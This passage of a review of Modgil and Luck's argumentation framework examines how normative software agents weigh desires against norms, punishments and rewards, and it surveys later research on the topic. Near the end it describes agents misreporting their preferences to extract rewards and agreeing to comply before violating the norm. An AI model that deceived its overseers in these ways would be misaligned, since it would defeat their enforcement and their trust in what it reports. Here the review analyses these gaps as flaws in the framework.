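|---|---|---|
| B1 | Cheap hotel | Nothing |
| B2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| C1 | Waikiki beach | Nothing |
| A3 | Cheap hotel | Nothing |
| B3 | Waikiki beach | Denying the funding |
| A4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| B4 | Cheap hotel | Providing the laptop |

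After a tie, neither part of the rule applies and the traveller still has nowhere to stay.

In the last row, no argument attacks A3, so the argument for denying the funding is still justified at the end of the debate. Earlier in the paper, Modgil and Luck say in general terms that agents adopt the goals claimed by justified arguments. Taken literally, this means the punishing agent would cut the funding of a traveller that has just agreed to comply. The update rule prevents this by allowing punishments only when the desire wins.

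The rule is needed because the goal rule behind A3 refers to the traveller's intention to attend a meeting and the type of meeting, but not to a violation. So in the second debate, a justified argument for a punishment shows that the threat is well founded, but whether anyone carries it out depends on what the traveller decides.

### What changes from Luck's earlier model

Modgil and Luck keep the four kinds of goal that López y López and colleagues distinguished (desires, normative goals, punishment goals and reward goals), as well as the ideas of hindering and benefiting. Their main change is to let other agents take part in the weighing.

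Under the earlier pressured strategy, the traveller would privately compare the importance of the beach with that of the Leipzig trip, and the others would see only its decision. Now the traveller has to put forward B3, and an enforcement agent may reply with an argument for the opposite preference. B3 is still close to the old importance function, since it comes without reasons. C1 is a better example of what argumentation adds, because it rests on a fact about the budget that others can dispute. If the norm agent had replied to C1 that the project had nearly run out of money, the reply and C1 would attack each other. Some preferred extensions would then include the beach and others the cheap hotel, and the traveller would need a further argument to win.

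In B4, one agent makes a claim about what another agent prefers, which no agent could do in the earlier model.

The default outcome also changes. Under the formal definition, a pressured agent that considers the beach and the funding equally important rejects the norm. In the Hawaii dispute, if nobody expresses a preference between them, A3's attack succeeds and the traveller complies, so an agent that wants to violate a norm despite the punishment now has to argue for doing so.

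For López y López and colleagues, an exception rules out punishment, whereas the traveller's exception in C1 only affects the ranking of the norm and the desire. The punishing agent makes its threat immediately afterwards.

The timing of enforcement is also new. In the earlier model, a defender could warn agents about the consequences in advance but acted after a violation, and the offender could not contest the grounds for punishment. In the Hawaii dispute, the punishing agent announces the punishment before the traveller has booked anything, so the traveller can contest the grounds. The traveller would have kept its funding if it had shown that the Leipzig meeting belonged to an EU project.

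Unlike the earlier goal update, the new rule adds intentions but never removes any. If the debate had ended with B3, the traveller would still intend to have funding for Leipzig, while the punishing agent would intend to deny it.

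## Gaps in the framework and its use in later research

Modgil and Luck's paper has had modest influence. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 15 citations of the Springer version in June 2026. Polberg cites the Dagstuhl version among works that develop or apply EAFs. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) summarises Modgil and Luck's account of how goals and norms conflict, but uses a different method. Joyce's 2020 master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, which went online in 2025, quotes their view that a framework should not take preferences as given and adopts it as a design principle.

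None of the three uses the framework itself. Most of the research relevant to its gaps was done in parallel, some of it by Modgil and Luck, each working with other co-authors.

### Plans and time

Modgil and Luck's agents adopt goals without checking that any plan can achieve them, and the paper leaves this check to future work. The definition of conflict also ignores time, so two goals can count as conflicting even when an agent could achieve both by doing things in a different order.

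Shams and colleagues avoid both problems by having the agent generate every possible plan and compare the plans as wholes. In their example, a software agent advises people who are responding to an earthquake. It has two goals, to run a hospital (worth 25) and to organise a survivors' camp (worth 18). One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, and each violation costs 5. Another requires the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison in it, and a violation costs 10. The utility of a plan $\pi$ is the value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of the norms it violates:

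$$Utility(\pi) = \sum_{g \in G_\pi} v(g) - \sum_{n \in N_{vol(\pi)}} c(n)$$

The program finds three plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | None | 25 |
| 2 | Hospital and camp | Shelter norm, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

Plan 2 breaks the same norm twice with one shelter because each detection of shocks starts a new ban. Plan 3 is the best, and it avoids the conflict by timing alone. Detecting shocks takes one time unit, evacuating the area five and securing it three, so building can start at time 9, when a ban that began at time 1 has expired. The example therefore doesn't show a case where an agent is right to violate a norm. It would if plan 3 were unavailable, since the agent would then break the norm twice rather than give up the camp.

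The numbers in this model are not open to argument. The designer assigns a camp the value 18, much as the agent in López y López's model assigns a holiday its importance. Numbers also do little to explain a decision to the people who have to carry it out. For that reason, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, replace the utilities with arguments about whole plans. These arguments represent what a plan does about each goal and norm, and conflicts between goals and norms become attacks. Each type of argument comes with critical questions that identify when it fails. Dung's semantics then determines which plans are justified, and a further comparison identifies the most preferred of them. In a 2016 paper, Shams, De Vos and colleagues had already used a dialogue to explain why a plan is justified.

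The 2019 version also assigns times to goals. The hospital needs medics, water and medicine from time 5 to time 8, so cutting off the water would defeat the goal during that period but not afterwards. A new norm forbids stopping the water within three time units of building a shelter. This norm and the duty to stop contaminated water contradict each other only if their periods overlap.

These models cover the decision of one agent. They don't include a second agent, responsible for enforcement, that could threaten the first, offer it a reward or question its priorities.

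### Reasons behind preferences

Gaertner and Toni, in *Preferences and Assumption-Based Argumentation for Conflict-Free Normative Agents*, had earlier used argumentation to resolve conflicts among an agent's norms, beliefs, desires and intentions. Each agent settles these conflicts using its own preferences, such as a total or partial ordering of the conflicting items. Modgil and Luck object that this leaves out how other agents influence the decision through punishments and rewards.

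The framework lets agents argue about preferences, but the Hawaii dispute contains few reasons for them. The traveller only asserts that the beach is worth more than the funding. Modgil and Luck also suggest at the start of the paper that an agent might defend a violation by arguing that it serves the system better than compliance would, but no one in the Hawaii dispute argues this. The traveller points out that the budget is large, which makes the beach affordable but does not show that anyone else gains from it.

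Bench-Capon and Modgil's *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (2017) develops the missing kind of argument, although it does not cite the 2008 paper. It starts from the social values that a norm exists to promote, such as safety. For example, bollards at the entrance to a park protect the people inside by keeping cars out. But if someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep the ambulance out, and the norm defeats its own purpose. An agent that knows the purpose can recognise such a case even if the designer never thought of it.

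They also criticise BDI agents in general. A BDI agent can explain why a desire is active at the moment, but not why it has that desire at all. For example, the traveller's goal rule explains that it wants the beach because Hawaii is hot and it will be there for a conference, but nothing explains why hot weather should make it want a beach.

Their main example is a driver in Britain, where the law says to keep left. A stationary obstacle blocks the lane and another car is approaching. Both cars can still stop safely. Since the outcome depends on both drivers, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider pairs of actions:

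- If the driver stops, it loses only its own progress.
- If it moves into the right-hand lane and the other driver stops, only the other driver loses progress.
- If it moves right and the other driver keeps going, they collide head-on, and both lose progress and safety.
- If it mounts the pavement, it may hit pedestrians.

Most people would stop. But when no car is approaching, moving right puts no one at risk and is better than stopping or mounting the pavement. The values therefore help the driver decide both whether and how to break the law. In the Hawaii dispute, there is only one way to violate the norm, so the values only help decide whether to violate it.

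Bench-Capon and Modgil warn that the threat of punishment can deter violations that ought to happen, and this applies to the 2008 framework. The traveller has already justified its claim that the desire outranks the norm when the punishing agent speaks, but to keep to its desire it must argue separately that the beach is worth the punishment. Similarly, an ambulance driver who had shown that the rescue mattered more than the parking rules would then have to argue that it also mattered more than the fine.

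Values need an ordering too, and more than one ordering may be morally acceptable. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest inferring a society's ordering from its court decisions, or from fables and parables that people wrote to recommend one. They leave for future work how agents could argue for different orderings in an EAF.

They did this work two years later, in a short paper and a longer report. In the report, *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) use Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. One argument is for working in summer, because food in winter preserves life, and the other is for playing, because it gives pleasure. As in the Hawaii dispute, a preference for life over pleasure attacks the second argument's attack on the first. But here the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs supports the preference. It places food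 on the lowest and most basic level and, on their reading, the pleasure of play on the highest. An argument from Maslow's theory defeats the contrary preference, so the argument for working is justified.

Maslow's hierarchy is less helpful when the needs belong to different agents, because it ranks the needs of one individual. In winter the ant has to decide whether to share its surplus with a starving grasshopper, and the hierarchy does not determine whether the ant's enjoyment should give way to the grasshopper's survival. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that they need other values here, such as justice and mercy. Conflicts between desires and norms often involve different agents in this way, because one agent has the desire and the norm protects others.

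### Exceptions

*Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) treats a norm as an argument that attacks the argument for doing what the norm forbids. An exception attacks that attack, so the norm itself remains undefeated, and someone who relies on the exception has not violated it.

They apply this to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The amendment attacks the argument for searching, and a warrant blocks the attack. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court added an exception for cars, since a car may be gone before the police can get a warrant. The ruling left unclear whether the exception applied when the police had time to get one. In the EAF, the possibility of getting a warrant attacks the car exception. Later decisions held that people can expect less privacy in a car, and this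 argument blocks the attack. If the car is on private land, the argument about lowered privacy is defeated, and the police need a warrant.

In the Hawaii dispute, having an exception did not protect the traveller from punishment. For Bench-Capon and Modgil, by contrast, an exception that permits something mainly serves to release others from their duty to punish. Their account also fits Modgil and Luck's concluding suggestion that resolving conflicts could help to refine a system's norms. If the same justified violation recurs, lawmakers can turn it into an exception so that agents no longer have to argue for it each time.

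### Conflicts between norms

Modgil and Luck believe that their approach would also work for conflicts between two norms, but they do not try it. The general framework would need a change first, because its goal attacks hold only between arguments of different agents. If one norm agent put forward two incompatible normative goals, the two arguments would not attack each other, and both could be justified.

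Luck was also working on norms and argumentation with other colleagues at the time. *Argumentation for Normative Reasoning* (Oren, Luck and Norman, 2008) proposes a general reasoning procedure inspired by argumentation. *An Argumentation Inspired Heuristic for Resolving Normative Conflict*, by Oren, Luck and colleagues, addresses conflicts between norms directly, treating each norm as an argument and each conflict as an attack. The agent keeps the norms in a preferred extension and permanently drops the others.

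Joyce describes how they tested this by generating systems of 16 norms with 1 to 240 conflicts. They ran ten trials for each number of conflicts and counted the norms that remained. For comparison, they also found the largest conflict-free set and dropped norms in random order. All three methods kept fewer norms as the number of conflicts rose.

Joyce's own method draws on graph colouring. Each norm is a point, and a line joins any two norms that conflict. An algorithm colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means that norms of one colour never conflict. The agent then scores each colour $c$ and adopts the norms of the best one. One of the scores is

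$$h_{\succ}(c) = \sum_{v \,:\, \phi(v) = c} \left|\{v' : \{v, v'\} \in E,\ v \succ v'\}\right|,$$

where $\phi(v)$ is the colour of norm $v$, $E$ is the set of conflicts, and $v \succ v'$ means that $v$ takes priority over $v'$. In other words, a colour gets a point for each conflict that one of its norms wins. Priority can depend on which norm comes from the higher authority, which is more recent or which is more specific. (The printed definitions for recency and specificity are the wrong way round, but this does not affect the general formula.) A second version of the algorithm goes on to add any remaining norm that conflicts with none of those already chosen.

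Joyce proves that the second version always yields a complete extension, an admissible set that contains every argument acceptable with respect to it. This set is also always a preferred extension in Dung's sense, because adding any other norm would cause a conflict. Joyce does not claim this, having defined a preferred extension as the admissible set with the most members.

The experiments repeat the earlier test with 16 norms. When the agent picks the colour with the most norms, it keeps about as many norms as the earlier study's curve shows for the largest conflict-free set, and fewer than the curve shows for preferred extensions. That comparison is suspect because a preferred extension is itself conflict-free, so it cannot be larger than the largest conflict-free set. The two curves' labels may be swapped.

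Joyce takes a more useful idea, curtailment, from earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The agent keeps a lower-priority norm but ignores it whenever it can follow a higher-priority norm that applies. An agent with a duty to work from nine to five and a duty to take lunch from twelve to one can then keep both, and works except at lunchtime.

Joyce makes limited use of the 2008 paper. The priorities come from properties of the norms instead of an arbitrary ranking, but no agent can argue that, for example, the older norm should win in a particular case. Joyce also wants to settle the conflicts in advance so that the agent doesn't have to reason about norms while in use, whereas Modgil and Luck want agents to argue because designers cannot foresee every situation.

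Criado, Black and Luck, in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, consider agents that play several roles at once, where one role may oblige an agent to bring about a state that another forbids. They resolve such inconsistencies by maximising coherence, looking for the commitments that fit together best. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) takes a purely logical approach and proves that common strategies for resolving norm conflicts follow from a single system, in which new information can override earlier conclusions. In one of its examples, a sister who said weeks ago not to help her cook has just asked for help with the vegetables.

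### Running the debate and checking the result

Modgil and Luck apply their definitions to a debate that has already ended. They leave the dialogue protocol, which would set the moves each agent may make and when the debate stops, for future work. They also postpone algorithms and a prototype, so they have no experiments showing how the framework performs.

The missing protocol matters a great deal because the outcome of the Hawaii dispute changes with almost every new argument. An agent that could end the debate whenever it chose could often get its way.

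The framework also lacks any check on what agents do after the argument. Enforcement agents adopt their punishments and rewards according to who won, so a traveller could agree to the cheap hotel, collect the laptop and then book a room on the beach. Detecting this would require a definition of violation that refers to actions, and someone to observe them. Shams and colleagues provide such a definition. In its simplest form, an agent violates an obligation if it has not started the required action by the deadline, and a prohibition if it starts the forbidden action before the deadline.

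Bench-Capon and Modgil note that violations of norms such as keeping agreements are not always easy to recognise, and that punishing them can be a burden. They cite simulations by Luck and others in which norms collapsed unless agents also punished those who failed to punish violators. One remedy they describe is for members of a society to pay a small levy to hire an enforcer.

### Combined incentives and false preferences

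Another consequence of the definitions, which Modgil and Luck do not discuss, is that an agent cannot add a punishment and a reward together when weighing them against a desire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traveller values the beach at 6, the Leipzig funding at 4 and the laptop at 4. It can truthfully say that the beach is worth more than the funding, which blocks the attack from the punishment, and more than the laptop, which blocks the attack from the reward. If nobody disputes these claims, it goes to the beach, even though by complying it would have kept the funding and gained the laptop, worth 8 together.

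This happens because every attack comes from a single argument, and agents compare arguments in pairs. A designer could combine two penalties into one punishment goal, but could not combine a penalty and a reward this way, because enforcement agents punish only if the desire wins and reward only if it loses. The utility formula of Shams and colleagues avoids this problem because it adds everything up.

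The other consequence is that an agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the traveller would really give up the beach to keep its funding. If it admits this, it complies and gets nothing extra. If it claims to prefer the beach, the rewarding agent may offer the laptop, and the traveller can then comply and have both the laptop and the funding. If no offer comes, the traveller loses funding that it values more than the beach, unless it can take back its claim, which is unclear without a protocol. An enforcement agent could reply that the traveller is bluffing, but the two claims would then attack each other, and a further argument would have to decide between them.
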